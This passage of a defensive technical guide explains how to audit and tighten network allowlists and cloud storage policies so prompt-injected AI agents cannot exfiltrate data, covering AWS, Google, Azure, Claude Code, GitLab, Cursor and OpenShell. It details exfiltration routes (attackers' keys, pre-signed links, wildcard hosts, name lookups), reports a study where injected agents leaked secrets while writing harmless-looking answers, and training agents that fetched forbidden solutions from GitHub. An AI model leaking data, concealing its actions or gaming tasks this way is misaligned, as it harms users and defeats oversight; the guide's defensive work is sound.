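AWS's sample statements let the agent only read from the first two buckets, so it can't leave a file there. The second and third names contain a wildcard, and the sample for the second has no condition on who owns the bucket. It isn't clear whether a stranger could register a matching name. If so, the agent could still send out data by putting it in the name of a file it asks to read, and the bucket's owner could find that name in the access log, as with Azure Blob storage. An administrator who can find out the full bucket name, or the AWS account that owns it, should specify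 it in the statement.

These exceptions are for AgentCore Runtime, which hosts the agent itself. The code that Code Interpreter runs probably doesn't need them. A customer can give the interpreter its own subnet (a section of the VPC) and a separate endpoint whose policy leaves out the exceptions.

A broad rule can also block requests that some AWS services make on a customer's behalf. AWS's *Perimeter implementation* recommends exempting these requests from rules that deny access by using the condition `aws:PrincipalIsAWSService`. For production use, AWS recommends its fuller set of sample policies, which includes such exceptions, over short examples.

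### Another account's credentials and pre-signed links

In the Files API thefts, the agent uploaded data with the attacker's key. The same attack is possible with S3, and some AWS controls wouldn't stop it. A service control policy, which limits what an organisation's own accounts may do, can also use `aws:ResourceOrgID`. But according to AWS, that policy governs which resources the organisation's own identities can access, while the endpoint policy governs what anyone on its network can access. The attacker's credentials belong to an account outside the organisation, so the service control policy doesn't apply to them.

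The endpoint policy applies to every caller on the connection. If injected code uses the attacker's credentials to request the attacker's bucket, the request fails both conditions. An unsigned request to a public bucket also fails, because it has no organisation to match. AWS evaluates the policy on its side, where it can read the request, so the customer doesn't need a proxy that decrypts traffic, like the one Anthropic had to build for Cowork.

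A pre-signed link is a web address signed with somebody's credentials. Until the link expires, anyone who has it can read or write one particular file, and S3 treats the request as coming from the signer. Sonrai found that sandboxed code could use these links to reach private buckets outside the organisation. The endpoint policy should refuse them, as it refuses the attacker's credentials, because the signer and the bucket are both outside the organisation. An administrator can confirm this by creating a link to a harmless file in an unrelated test account and opening it from inside the VPC.

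Injected code can also use the agent's role to sign a link to one of the company's own files. If it manages to send the link out, the attacker can download the file from outside the network, where the company's endpoint policy doesn't apply. The code only has to get a web address past the network controls, even if the file is several gigabytes. To prevent the download, the company needs a rule on the bucket. AWS gives an example that accepts requests only from AWS services or from the organisation's own endpoints, which it identifies with the `aws:VpceOrgID` condition. The same rule prevents stolen role credentials from being used on that bucket from outside the network.

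### Traffic that avoids the endpoint

An endpoint policy applies only to requests that go through the endpoint. A gateway endpoint carries traffic only to buckets in its own region. If the VPC also has a NAT gateway, which gives private machines access to the internet, a request to a bucket in another region leaves through the NAT gateway and bypasses the policy.

AgentCore's Browser tool makes this more likely, because it needs internet access and AWS tells customers to provide it through a NAT gateway. If Browser and Code Interpreter share subnets, the interpreter gets that route too. It's safer to put the interpreter in a separate subnet with no route to the NAT gateway.

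Where the code needs outside sites, AWS Network Firewall can filter connections by domain. HKU SPACE's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026), a repost of an AWS article, recommends it for AgentCore tools inside a VPC. Like other hostname filters, it can allow too much. An entry for `*.amazonaws.com` would let the agent reach other customers' buckets in other regions, because those requests go out through the firewall rather than the endpoint.

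### The same questions on Google Cloud and Azure

Google's counterpart is VPC Service Controls. The administrator draws a perimeter around a set of Google Cloud projects and chooses the services to protect, such as Cloud Storage. Programs inside can use storage in those projects, and Google refuses requests that cross the perimeter unless the administrator has written a rule allowing them. The agent's network must also send its traffic through the restricted addresses Google provides for this purpose.

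Azure's service endpoint policies are simpler. The administrator attaches one to a subnet and lists the storage accounts that machines there may use. An entry can also cover every storage account in a resource group or a subscription, the units Azure customers use to organise their resources. As on AWS, a subnet that has an endpoint but no policy can reach any customer's storage account.

| Question | AWS endpoint policy | Google VPC Service Controls | Azure service endpoint policy |
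|---|---|---|---|
| What can the rule specify? | An organisation, an account or a bucket | The projects inside a perimeter | A storage account, a resource group or a subscription |
| Can injected code use a stranger's credentials on the stranger's storage? | No, if the policy checks who owns the bucket | No, unless an egress rule allows it | No, unless the list includes that storage account |
| Does a pre-signed link get round the rule? | It shouldn't, because the bucket's owner is still a stranger | It shouldn't, for the same reason | It shouldn't, because the storage account is still off the list |
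| How does the administrator permit the provider's own storage? | With a statement for each bucket | With an egress rule where a service needs one | With ready-made entries for certain Microsoft services |
| Does the rule keep outsiders away from the company's own storage? | No, the bucket needs a rule of its own | Yes, for projects inside the perimeter | No, the storage account needs its own firewall rules |

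AWS's policy is the most precise of the three, since it can check the caller and the bucket separately and name a single bucket. Azure's policy doesn't check the caller, but this matters little here because whether a stranger can read the data depends on the destination. Google's policy works in both directions, but a large perimeter lets an agent write to a great deal of storage, as an organisation-wide rule does on AWS.

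### A public bucket of one's own

Ownership checks assume that outsiders can't read the company's own storage. If one of the company's buckets is public, an agent can put data there and still pass the check, and an attacker needs only the bucket and file names to read it. An agent can also expose data without an attacker's involvement if it saves a backup to a public bucket because that bucket is convenient.

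Google Cloud's *Exfiltration* describes a rule that uses audit logs to detect when an AI agent exports data from Cloud SQL, Google's managed database service, to a publicly accessible bucket that the organisation owns. The sample alert has high severity and records the agent's identity, the database, the destination file and how much the agent exported. Google suggests contacting the project's owner and considering whether to suspend the agent's permissions during the investigation.

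In this case, the agent requests an export from the database service and Google's servers write the file to the bucket, so the data doesn't pass through the agent's network. A proxy beside the agent would intercept a short command at most. Google therefore recommends VPC Service Controls to limit who can request an export.

The alert is useful but limited. It depends on a log entry, so the export has already started by the time anyone sees it, and a bot that scans for open buckets may find the file first. The alert also covers only database exports, so detecting an agent that writes an ordinary spreadsheet to the same public bucket would require a different rule.

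Prevention is easier, because AWS, Google and Azure each have a setting that blocks public access to storage regardless of the permissions on individual files. The agent's role shouldn't be able to change that setting. Companies that need public buckets, for example to serve images on a website, can keep them in a separate account and leave that account out of the agent's endpoint policy. The condition in AWS's example covers the whole organisation, so it doesn't exclude that account.

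## A worked audit of Claude Code's default allowlist

An endpoint policy protects only a network that the organisation controls. Customers using Claude Code's cloud sessions have no private network to attach such a policy to, and depend mainly on an allowlist. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* gives the default list, so anyone can audit it before giving an agent access to private code. Anthropic changed the list between 28 July and 22 November 2026, and the November version is the one to start from.

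### The steps

An auditor can work through any agent's allowlist in this order:

1. Collect the effective policy, which means every list that applies to the agent, whether denials override permissions, and any traffic that skips the lists.
2. Expand each wildcard into the services it admits.
3. For each service, find out whether anyone can open an account, where a request names the tenant, what the service stores or logs, and who can read it.
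4. Write down which task needs the entry.
5. Decide whether to remove the entry, narrow it to one tenant, mediate it through a proxy or mirror that checks more than the hostname, or accept the risk.
6. Test the result from inside the agent's environment.
7. Repeat the audit when the vendor changes its defaults, someone adds a host, or the agent gets a new tool.

The questions about each service build on four that PromptArmor asks before approving a domain:

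- Does the service give users their own addresses, which they can monitor?
- Does it have an API that an injected agent could call with an attacker's key?
- Could the agent submit content to a place on the service that the attacker controls, such as a form?
- Does an untrusted party run the domain itself?

A yes to any of these questions is reason enough to examine an entry more closely. But the questions apply to one domain at a time, so they don't cover traffic that is never checked against the allowlist.

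Expanding wildcards also requires knowing the product's matching rules. In Docker's *Network policies*, `*.example.com` doesn't match `example.com` itself, and `example.com` doesn't match its subdomains. Kiro, a coding agent from AWS, uses `.example.com` in custom lists to cover both. An entry copied from one product to another may therefore permit more or less than its author intended.

### Traffic that skips the allowlist

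Each Claude Code cloud session runs in an environment, a saved group of settings that includes one of three network levels. The None level blocks outside hosts, Full allows all of them, and Limited allows only those on a list. According to Anthropic, at least four kinds of traffic bypass that list.

GitHub traffic goes through a separate proxy, which keeps the user's real GitHub credentials outside the virtual machine. The proxy answers API requests only for repositories attached to the session and returns a 403 error for others. GitHub is therefore one of the better-protected services here, but the agent can push to any branch of an attached repository, so a prompt-injected agent could publish data if that repository is public. An attacker can also send the agent instructions in a file committed to a public repository, because the agent can still read such files through `raw.githubusercontent.com`,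 which is on the default list.

Connectors, which link Claude to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), send their traffic through Anthropic's servers. A connector that can write to a shared document can therefore send data out even when network access is set to None, so the auditor has to list connectors separately.

Network secrets are easier to overlook. They are API keys that Anthropic's agent proxy adds to requests for hosts the customer lists, and storing one opens those hosts to the session, whatever its network level. Some users can list hosts with a wildcard, and a secret for `*.azurewebsites.net` would open every Azure customer's function on that domain. Under the matching rule Anthropic describes, the proxy would also add the organisation's key to requests for an attacker's function, and the attacker could record it. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this, but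 listing an exact hostname avoids the risk.

The last exemption covers Claude Code's own connection to Anthropic's API, which works even at None. The default list includes `api.anthropic.com` anyway, presumably for commands that Claude runs.

An organisation may have to collect many of these policies, because Anthropic offers no allowlist that an administrator can push to every environment. An owner can create a shared environment with a standard list, but members can still pick their personal environments from the same menu. Traffic from sessions in a self-hosted environment leaves through the organisation's own network and needs a separate audit.

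### What "Allow package managers" permits

In the settings dialog, the default list is a checkbox labelled "Allow package managers", which is ticked in new environments. The November list has 132 entries, twelve of them wildcards. Some are package sources, such as Maven and the Go module proxy, but the label is misleading because the list also includes three cloud storage services, two monitoring services and several code hosts where anyone can open an account. Someone who ticks the box to install a library allows access to all of these.

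Seven groups in the July list, including the npm and PyPI hosts, are missing from the November version. But Anthropic said in November that the default covers npm, PyPI, RubyGems and crates.io, so an auditor should assume that all seven groups still apply, with the hosts listed in July.

Anthropic describes no way to delete a single default entry, so an administrator who objects to one has to clear the checkbox and type in the hosts the project needs.

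Which hosts those are depends on the project. Suppose Acme keeps a Node.js application on GitHub. Its tests read sample files from one S3 bucket, and the live application, which runs elsewhere, sends telemetry to Honeycomb. The table gives Acme's decisions on twelve entries. Providers sometimes change how they build addresses, so before writing a rule, Acme should check where in the address each provider identifies the tenant.

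| Entry | What it admits | Where the tenant appears | Which outsider could read the data | Acme's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `*.amazonaws.com` | S3 buckets, API Gateway functions and most AWS service APIs | Hostname, path or credential, depending on the service | The owner of the bucket, function or credential | Narrow to the test bucket's hostname |
| `*.api.aws` | Newer addresses for AWS service APIs | Mostly the credential | The owner of the credential | Remove |
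| `*.googleapis.com` | Google's APIs, including Cloud Storage and Gemini | Hostname, path or credential | The owner of the bucket or project | Remove, with `storage.googleapis.com` |
| `*.r2.cloudflarestorage.com` | R2, Cloudflare's object storage | Hostname | The owner of the bucket | Remove |
| `gist.github.com` | Text snippets posted by GitHub users | Path for reading, credential for posting | Anyone with the link | Remove, then test, because GitHub traffic skips the list |
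| `gitlab.com` | Code projects | Path | The project's members, or everyone if it is public | Remove |
| `registry.npmjs.org` | npm packages | Path, with a credential for publishing | Anyone who can download the package | Mediate through a mirror that only downloads |
| `*.datadoghq.com` | Datadog's dashboard, API and log collector | Credential | The owner of the key | Remove, with `http-intake.logs.datadoghq.com` |
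| `api.honeycomb.io` | Honeycomb's collector and API | Credential | The owner of the key | Remove, because only the live application needs it |
| `*.packagecloud.io` | Package repositories | Path | The owner of the repository | Remove, with `packagecloud.io` |
| `api.anthropic.com` | Claude models and stored files | Credential | The owner of the key | Remove, then test |
| `nodejs.org` | The Node.js project's own website | It has no tenants | Nobody, since outsiders can't read its logs | Accept |

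Some entries in the default list overlap, so anyone who copies the list and deletes a wildcard can still leave some of the hosts it covered reachable. Deleting `*.googleapis.com` leaves `storage.googleapis.com`, which serves every Cloud Storage customer. Deleting the Datadog wildcard likewise leaves a separate entry for Datadog's log collector.

GitHub's API requests pass through a proxy that checks the repository, but Anthropic describes no such check for GitLab or Bitbucket. A prompt-injected agent might therefore be able to push Acme's code to an attacker's project on either service, using the attacker's token. Acme uses neither service, so it loses nothing by removing them from the allowlist.

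The list doesn't include Azure Blob storage, Google Apps Script, Google Forms or webhook.site, all of which appear in the documented attacks. The plain entry `azure.com` shouldn't admit customers' subdomains, because Anthropic marks its wildcards with an asterisk. An attacker who had used Azure would have to switch to S3, Google Cloud Storage or R2, which would take little effort.

The code editor Cursor gives its customers a warning that also applies to Acme's S3 rule. Its cloud agents upload screenshots and videos to a single bucket, and Cursor's *Secrets & Network* tells customers to allow that bucket's exact hostname. Cursor calls the regional wildcard, `*.s3.us-east-1.amazonaws.com`, an exfiltration path, and Claude Code's default is broader than that wildcard.

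### Changes between July and November

Comparing the groups that appear in both versions gives these changes:

| Group | Added by November | Gone by November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | `claude.com`, `support.claude.com`, `anthropic.com`, `www.anthropic.com` | `statsig.anthropic.com` |
| Container images | `production.cloudfront.docker.com` | None |
| Cloud platforms | `*.r2.cloudflarestorage.com` | None |
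| Java packages | `maven.google.com`, `plugins-artifacts.gradle.org` | None |
| Monitoring | None | Three Sentry entries, three Statsig entries and `browser-intake-us5-datadoghq.com` |

The monitoring removals are probably real, because the rest of that group is still listed. They help, but an attacker who wants a telemetry collector can still use Datadog or Honeycomb.

R2 matters more than the other additions because it gives an attacker another place to store large files. Anthropic doesn't explain the wildcard entry. Docker Hub serves some image layers from R2, and Anthropic added another Docker host in the same period, so the wildcard may be there for image downloads. If so, the one R2 hostname that Docker uses would be enough, and projects that don't download images need neither the wildcard nor that hostname.

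Anthropic changed other parts of the policy too. In July the agent could push only to the session's current branch, whereas in November Anthropic advised customers to restrict branches with GitHub's own rules. Since July, Anthropic has also added network secrets and exempted them from the allowlist. The default level, formerly "Trusted", is now "Limited" with the checkbox ticked.

An organisation that relied on the default in July would probably have gained access to R2 without editing anything. If auditors save a dated copy of the list with each audit, the next auditor can find such a change just by comparing two text files.

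### What the list can't settle

Anthropic describes the security proxy for its cloud sessions only in general terms. The July description included content filtering and a log of the hostnames that sessions look up, but the November description omits both. Anthropic may have dropped these functions or merely shortened the page.

The proxy might therefore refuse an upload to a listed host. It could limit the size of uploads to cloud storage, for example, or reject an API key from another Anthropic account, as Cowork's proxy does. The published policy permits `*.amazonaws.com`, but a file sent to a stranger's bucket might still not arrive.

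However, undescribed checks are a poor reason to keep a broad entry, because a customer can't review them and Anthropic could change them without notice. It makes sense to write the allowlist as though they didn't exist and then test which traffic gets through.

### Sending a marker to a second account

A marker test answers the question that matters most about an entry, which is whether data from the agent's environment can reach somebody else's account. The tester plays both parts, using harmless text and an account that they own:

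1. Open a second account on the service, outside the organisation, and find where uploads or events appear in it.
2. Make up two random phrases that occur nowhere else and contain no real data.
3. Send one phrase to the second account from an ordinary computer, to confirm that the account and the software work.
4. Send the other phrase in the same way from inside the agent's environment.
5. Look for both phrases in the second account, then delete them and revoke any key used in the test.

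If the phrase sent from the agent's environment arrives, the service is an egress point under the current policy. If only the phrase sent from the ordinary computer arrives, something on the agent's side blocked the other phrase. The tester should read the error before concluding that the allowlist was responsible, because cloud storage services also return a 403 when a bucket's permissions are wrong.

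Acme would run the test on S3 after narrowing its entry. Sending a marker to a bucket in the second AWS account should fail, and the agent's tests should still be able to read the sample files in Acme's own bucket. The second check is needed because a policy that blocks everything would pass the first. Acme should also test `gist.github.com` and `api.anthropic.com`, because either may stay reachable after Acme removes it from the list.

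Claude can refuse to send the marker, as it often did when Rehberger planted an API key, and the tester then doesn't learn whether the network would have blocked the request. Claude runs every command in a cloud session, so the tester can't open a shell and send the marker directly. A SessionStart hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically when a session begins, can send it without Claude's agreement. The session must have only one repository, because Anthropic doesn't run a repository's hooks in sessions with several. A setup script is a worse choice because it runs before Claude Code connects to the agent proxy, so it can't test network secrets.

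The tester should repeat the test for each tool with its own route to the network, such as a page-fetching tool or a connector. After changing the settings, the tester should wait briefly before testing again, because Anthropic says existing sessions pick up a new network setting within about a minute. Changing the allowed hosts also reruns the setup script, so a missing package host often shows up as a failed installation.

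### Why the agent's answer is poor evidence

A tester who reads only the agent's final answer will miss most leaks. *Silent Egress*, by researchers at eBay, measured this with an assistant that fetched a preview of any web page the user mentioned. The user always asked it to summarise the page. The researchers hid an instruction in the page to send a secret to their collection server, and counted the requests that arrived.

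They put the instruction in the page's title, description, body or link text. The page was reachable directly or through redirects, and the instruction asked for the secret in one piece or in four. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

Requests reached the collection server in 423 of the 480 runs. In 95% of these successful attacks, the assistant's answer looked harmless, so a reviewer checking only answers would have missed about 400 leaks. The researchers also ran 120 tests with ordinary pages, and the server received nothing. A log of either tool calls or network traffic would have shown the leaks, so an audit should keep at least one of these, preferably one that the agent can't edit.

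The leak rate is weak evidence about current products. The study used a single small model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and placed the secret directly in its context with almost no protective instructions. The researchers chose this setup to favour the attacker. They argue that stronger models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but didn't test any. The rate at which the answer hides the leak is more likely to apply to current products, because an agent using a model of any size can send a request and then write an ordinary summary.

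A smaller experiment compared defences, again with 30 runs for each. Telling the model never to follow instructions from web pages cut successful leaks from 100% to 67%. Marking the page's text as untrusted made no difference on its own, but using both cut the rate to 57%. An allowlist stopped every leak, although the model attempted one in all 30 runs.

That last result is encouraging but narrow. The researchers deliberately put the attacker's server on a domain that no reasonable allowlist would include, so the test doesn't cover an attacker with an account on a permitted service. They acknowledge that attackers can also use compromised sites or redirects on trusted ones.

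Filters that searched addresses for suspicious words or random-looking text also stopped every leak, but the model attempted leaks much less often when they were on. The reason for the drop is unclear, since these filters act only after the model has written a request, and the result is therefore a weak basis for choosing a filter.

### GitLab's ready-made probe

Before testing whose account receives the data, an auditor should confirm that the network policy is running. The code host GitLab published a guide to this in late 2026 for its Duo Agent Platform, whose agents can run as automated jobs called flows. GitLab sandboxes these jobs with Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, but only if the job's software image contains that program, the session runs on one of GitLab's job runners, and the job has permission to create the isolated namespaces the sandbox needs.

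If one of these conditions fails, the flow runs anyway, without the sandbox or its network policy. The job log contains a warning, but the agent may finish normally, so nobody has a reason to read the log. Administrators should turn on "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", a setting added in GitLab 19.6 that makes the job fail instead. GitLab cautions that it can't guarantee isolation for projects that use their own image or a setup script, because the setting relies on finding the sandbox program and those projects can supply their own copy.

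The guide includes a test project called Sandbox Probe. Its agent runs two fixed scripts and posts their output, so it doesn't choose the checks or interpret the results. The scripts make 14 checks, covering the configuration, attempts to write to protected files, and requests to five domains. The report first shows whether the sandbox is active. If it isn't, the remaining results describe an unprotected job.

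GitLab reports running the probe on 16 October 2026 in two modes and again on 17 November in one. Flexible mode lets a project add hosts to its group's allowlist, while strict mode ignores the additions. All 14 results matched expectations each time. The domain `example.com`, which only the project had allowed, was reachable in flexible mode and blocked in strict mode. The proxy blocked the Python registry `pypi.org`, which was on both the recommended list and the project's denylist, so the denylist takes precedence. The proxy also blocked a control domain that was on neither list.

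The proxy gives the same error for every blocked domain, including those on the denylist, so the error doesn't show which rule blocked the domain. The probe also doesn't cover traffic to private network addresses, which bypasses the proxy. Users can replace the five domains with their own and specify which should pass, so the probe is easy to repeat after each change.

Sandbox Probe tests whether a domain is reachable, but a marker test is still needed to show whose account can receive data there, even for GitLab's own domain. GitLab's *security considerations* describes the default as access to the customer's GitLab instance only. That rule is narrow for a company that runs GitLab on its own servers, but a gitlab.com customer's instance is a public service where anyone can open a project. The sample configuration in GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* permits both `gitlab.com`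 and `*.gitlab.com`. A denylist entry wouldn't help, because the proxy permits the instance before it consults the denylist. An injected agent might therefore be able to push data to a stranger's project with a token the stranger supplied. A second gitlab.com account would be enough to check this.

The sandbox also doesn't apply to GitLab's chat assistant or to GitLab agents that run in a developer's editor or terminal, according to GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems*. We can't infer anything about these from a successful probe.

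### Other vendors' defaults

Among the cloud versions of these coding agents, OpenAI's Codex starts with the narrowest internet access and Cursor with the widest. Codex's setup scripts can use the internet to install packages, but the agent has no access while it works unless someone turns it on for the environment. They can then choose a preset list of common package hosts, a list of their own, or unrestricted access.

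GitHub's Copilot agent has a firewall that is on by default, with a recommended allowlist of package registries and similar hosts. This is closer to Claude Code's arrangement. The firewall covers commands that the agent starts through its shell tool, but not MCP servers or setup steps, so an auditor has to check those separately.

Cursor's cloud agents have internet access by default and run terminal commands without asking. Cursor acknowledges that this makes data theft through prompt injection possible. Customers can limit an agent to Cursor's default domains plus their own, or to their own list alone. Even the stricter choice leaves Cursor's services and the code hosts reachable. An environment's setting overrides the user's, which overrides the team's, so agents may run under looser settings than a strict team default. Enterprise administrators can prevent this by locking the setting.

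Kiro has three levels of network access. The lowest reaches GitHub and GitLab so that the agent can fetch and update code, and the highest opens the whole internet. The middle level, "Common dependencies", resembles Claude Code's list and includes `amazonaws.com`, `azure.com` and `google.com`. In a customer's own list, a plain name like these would permit only that exact host. The built-in list probably works differently, because it also contains plain `debian.org` and `ubuntu.com`, and those distributions keep their packages on subdomains. If so, `google.com` would allow Google Forms and Apps Script, and `azure.com` would allow virtual machines that any Azure customer can name. A tester could check this for Google by sending a marker to a Google Form in their own account.

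## Rules that narrow an allowlist, and what they cost

If a marker sent from the agent's environment reaches an outsider's account, the administrator has to delete the allowlist entry or replace it with a tighter rule. Several products now offer rules that check more than the hostname. Which rule works depends mostly on where the service puts the tenant's name, and all of them block some legitimate work.

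### Exact hostnames

Where the hostname identifies the tenant, the easiest fix is to list it in full. The default policy of OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, did this in March 2026 for the code editor Cursor. NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* lists `cursor.blob.core.windows.net`, which is a single Azure storage account. Curl can reach that account but not an attacker's account on the same service. NVIDIA has since moved the default policy into a community software image, so the current entries may differ.

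GitLab's optional list of recommended domains is much looser. It includes `*.s3.amazonaws.com` and plain `storage.googleapis.com`, where any Amazon or Google customer can keep a bucket. GitLab leaves the list off by default and warns that an agent could use these domains to exfiltrate data. The list omits Sentry, Datadog and every other monitoring service.

An allowlist entry for one storage bucket may also admit others. GitHub's firewall for agents allows every subdomain of a listed domain. S3 bucket names can contain dots, so a stranger could register a bucket called `x.acme-reports`, whose hostname is a subdomain of the one for `acme-reports`. Ordinary software would reject the encryption certificate for that name, but injected code can skip the check. Anyone relying on such an entry should first test whether a subdomain gets through.

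Wildcards can also let data out through name lookups. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* warns that for database connections and other traffic OpenShell relays without inspection, a wildcard authorises a lookup of every matching name. Code can put data into the name it looks up, and whoever runs the domain's name server can read it. OpenShell accepts a wildcard only in the first part of a hostname and rejects `*.com`.

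### Paths and methods

A hostname rule can't distinguish one GitHub project from another. Docker warns that allowing github.com gives an agent access to everything users have posted there, and that the agent could use the site to exfiltrate data. A proxy that inspects TLS traffic can also check each request's path and method.

OpenShell's default policy uses this to let git download code but not publish it. To fetch from GitHub, git first sends a GET request for the repository's list of branches, then a POST request to an address ending in `git-upload-pack`. A push sends its POST to an address ending in `git-receive-pack`. The policy allows the two requests a fetch needs but not the POST that a push needs. A rule allowing only read methods would break fetching, because a fetch also needs a POST.

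The sample paths begin with a wildcard, so they cover every owner's repositories. The agent can still fetch hostile instructions from a stranger's project. An administrator can prevent that by writing the organisation's name into the path.

OpenShell also gives Claude Code read-only access to GitHub's API. In NVIDIA's *Set Up a Sandbox of Claude Code with a Custom GitHub Policy*, Claude tries to add a file to a repository, and the proxy refuses the request and logs its method, its path and the rule that applied. A team whose agent is supposed to open pull requests has to write a wider rule.

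The engine can't compensate for a broad rule. For example, version 0.0.8 of NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which builds on OpenShell, let git use any method and path on github.com.

When an administrator adds request rules to a host in OpenShell, the proxy defaults to audit mode, which logs requests that break the rules but still forwards them. The rules block nothing until someone switches the proxy to enforcement. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* recommends using audit mode to find mistakes in the rules before enforcing them.

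Even when enforced, OpenShell's "read-only" setting doesn't stop an agent from leaking data in a request's address, because the server receives the address and can log it whatever the request method. The policy therefore has to limit the agent to a specific tenant before it restricts the method. Once the agent can reach only Acme's bucket, any text hidden in an address ends up in Acme's own log.

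### Avalon-M1's ordered rules

General Reasoning, an AI company, needed path rules because its agents were looking up answers on GitHub. It was training Avalon-M1-Mini, a model that works as a team of agents, partly on real programming problems whose solutions were already on the site. In one set of tasks, the company removed the solution from the local copy of each project, but 24 of 66 sessions fetched it from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, and the rest scored 0.05.

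Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe in *Avalon-M1* the proxy they extended in response. Each sandbox has an ordered list of rules that allow or deny requests by host, path and method. Ready-made rules for common package registries come after that list, and the proxy refuses any request that matches no rule.

The order of the rules matters because a registry can also serve the forbidden content. Go's public module proxy will supply any later version of a public project, including the one with the fix, so the deny rules for that project and its forks have to come before the rule that permits Go packages.

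This is good evidence that agents will try a second permitted route when the first one closes, though it doesn't test defenses against data theft, since the agents were bringing information in. It also shows that a package registry can deliver content its name doesn't suggest, so an administrator has to consider what outsiders can put there.

### The program that makes the request

OpenShell can also tie a host to particular programs. The proxy identifies which program opened a connection and allows the connection only if the same rule lists both the program and the host. In the March policy, git could use the fetch rule but curl couldn't.

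This works poorly for programs that run whatever code they receive. The same policy let Python and the installer pip reach `github.com` and `api.github.com` without request rules, so that they could install packages. Injected Python code could have written to a GitHub repository with an attacker's token, even though git couldn't push. The rule for Claude Code's own connections also listed Node.js, which runs JavaScript, so a script could have reached `sentry.io` or uploaded a file to `api.anthropic.com` with somebody else's key. Both conclusions come from reading the policy, and a marker test would confirm them.

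Another weakness, described in OpenShell's later security guide, is that a rule can match either the program that opened the connection or any program that directly or indirectly launched that program. A rule that lists Claude Code should therefore also match a shell command that Claude Code runs. This would defeat an attempt to reserve Sentry for Claude Code's own error reports.

OpenShell records a fingerprint of each authorised program the first time it runs, and blocks the program if its file later changes. This stops injected code from replacing git with another program of the same name. It doesn't help with Python, because the attacker can use the genuine program.

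Program rules are still useful for tools with one narrow job. But they restrict which program can send data, while the risk depends on who can read it at the destination. It is safest to write the host and path rules as though any program in the sandbox could use them.

### Secrets and repositories at the proxy

When a service identifies the tenant only by a credential, the proxy has to control that credential. Claude Code's network secrets do part of this.

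Anthropic excludes some hosts from this feature, including its own API and the main npm, PyPI, Rust and Go registries. Storing a secret for one of these hosts doesn't give the session access to that host. The exclusion causes a problem for a company that keeps private packages on npm's public registry, because the proxy won't add the login token. The company would have to put the token in an environment variable, which every user of that environment can read, or move the packages elsewhere.

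For GitHub, the proxy's limit to repositories attached to the session is the tenant rule that an ordinary entry for github.com lacks. The proxy's restrictions also stop several routine tasks:

- The agent can't delete a branch or push a tag, so it can't publish a release that starts from a tag.
- It can't download a source archive from an unattached repository, even a public one.
- It can't use GraphQL, one of GitHub's two APIs. The commands `gh pr` and `gh issue` depend on it, and GitHub's project boards are available only through it.

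The GraphQL ban applies whatever token the agent supplies. The ban is blunt, but a path rule couldn't have separated GraphQL requests by repository, because they all go to one address and the repository name is in the request body.

OpenShell gives the agent a placeholder credential and ties the real one to a host, port and path. If the agent sends the placeholder anywhere else, the proxy returns a 403 error. Like Claude Code's credential masking, this protects the organisation's key but doesn't by itself stop the agent from using an attacker's key.

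OpenShell has a stronger option for AWS, in which the proxy can replace the signature on the agent's request with one made using the organisation's credential. An attacker's AWS key in the request then has no effect. The rule must still name the exact hostname, because an attacker can configure a bucket to accept uploads from anyone.

### Denials that nobody can lift

Claude Science, Anthropic's research application, blocks some destinations permanently inside the sandbox where it runs analysis code. Users can add domains to the sandbox's allowlist, but neither they nor a configuration file can unblock these:

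- services for pasting text or uploading files anonymously;
- chat and webhook addresses that accept data from someone without an account;
- reverse-tunnel services, which give a machine behind a firewall a public address;
- cloud storage addresses that put the bucket's name in the path.

The last item is a fixed rule based on tenant naming. Claude Science blocks `s3.amazonaws.com`, its regional versions, `storage.googleapis.com` and `r2.cloudflarestorage.com`, but a user can still add a bucket that has its own hostname. GitLab's recommended list includes two of the hosts that Claude Science blocks.

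Complying takes a modest amount of work. Anthropic tells customers who keep a package mirror or workflow data in cloud storage to use URLs with the bucket name in the hostname. Some older scripts and storage libraries put the name in the path instead and will need changing.

A permanent denial is useful when a tired user would otherwise approve webhook.site to finish a job. Permanent denials can't cover every logging service, though, and they don't check who owns a bucket that a user adds. They also don't apply to the application's own connections. An organisation that wants to control which buckets users add has to manage the allowlist centrally, which Claude Science also permits.

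### Package mirrors

A package mirror is a server that supplies copies of public packages. If the organisation runs one that only serves downloads, the agent no longer needs to contact a registry where strangers can publish, because the mirror does so instead.

Setting up a package mirror doesn't necessarily block the original hosts. When an administrator gives Claude Science a mirror for Python packages, the application removes `pypi.org`, its subdomains and `files.pythonhosted.org` from the allowlist. A mirror for conda, another package system, removes four conda entries but leaves `*.conda.io`. The npm, GitHub and R package hosts also stay on the list. The removed hosts stay unreachable if the organisation manages the list, but users who manage their own lists can add them back.

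Claude Science bypasses the company's outbound proxy and contacts the mirror directly when it builds an environment. The mirror therefore has to be reachable without the proxy, and the security team needs the mirror's own log to see this traffic because it won't appear in the proxy's log.

InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) reports GitLab's warning that if an allowed service is compromised, the agent can reach whatever that service can reach. A mirror should therefore have its own allowlist, containing only the registries it copies.

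### No network, or none after setup

The strictest rule allows no connections. Nobody has to judge tenants, and the rule suits jobs such as editing a document or running tests whose dependencies are already installed. Users can apply it in GitHub's agent workflows with an empty network setting, and an administrator can turn off networking for Claude Science's sandbox.

Podala Narasimha (2026) recommends in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that sandboxes for generated code normally have no outside access. If a task needs the internet, a person should first approve the access, and the traffic should go through an inspecting proxy. This is design advice, and the paper reports no measurements. Its sample policy for the agent itself also permits name lookups, which can carry data, as the AgentCore case showed. A test of "no network" should therefore include them.

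Many projects need the network only at the start. General Reasoning's proxy lets setup run under one policy and switches to the agent's policy before the agent runs its first command. During the switch, the proxy closes every connection opened under the old rules so that code can't open a connection during setup and keep using it afterwards. This disrupts work much less than a permanent ban, but the agent still can't install a package if it discovers halfway through that it needs one.

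### A permissive policy rewritten

Suppose that Acme, the invented company from the audit, also runs an agent on its own servers. Its first policy has four lines and lets any program send any request to these hosts:

```
*.amazonaws.com
api.honeycomb.io
github.com
registry.npmjs.org
```

The agent works on the application from the audit, in the repository `acme/shop`, so it needs the sample files in S3 but not Honeycomb. Acme can rewrite the policy like this:

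| Old line | New rule | What breaks |
|---|---|---|
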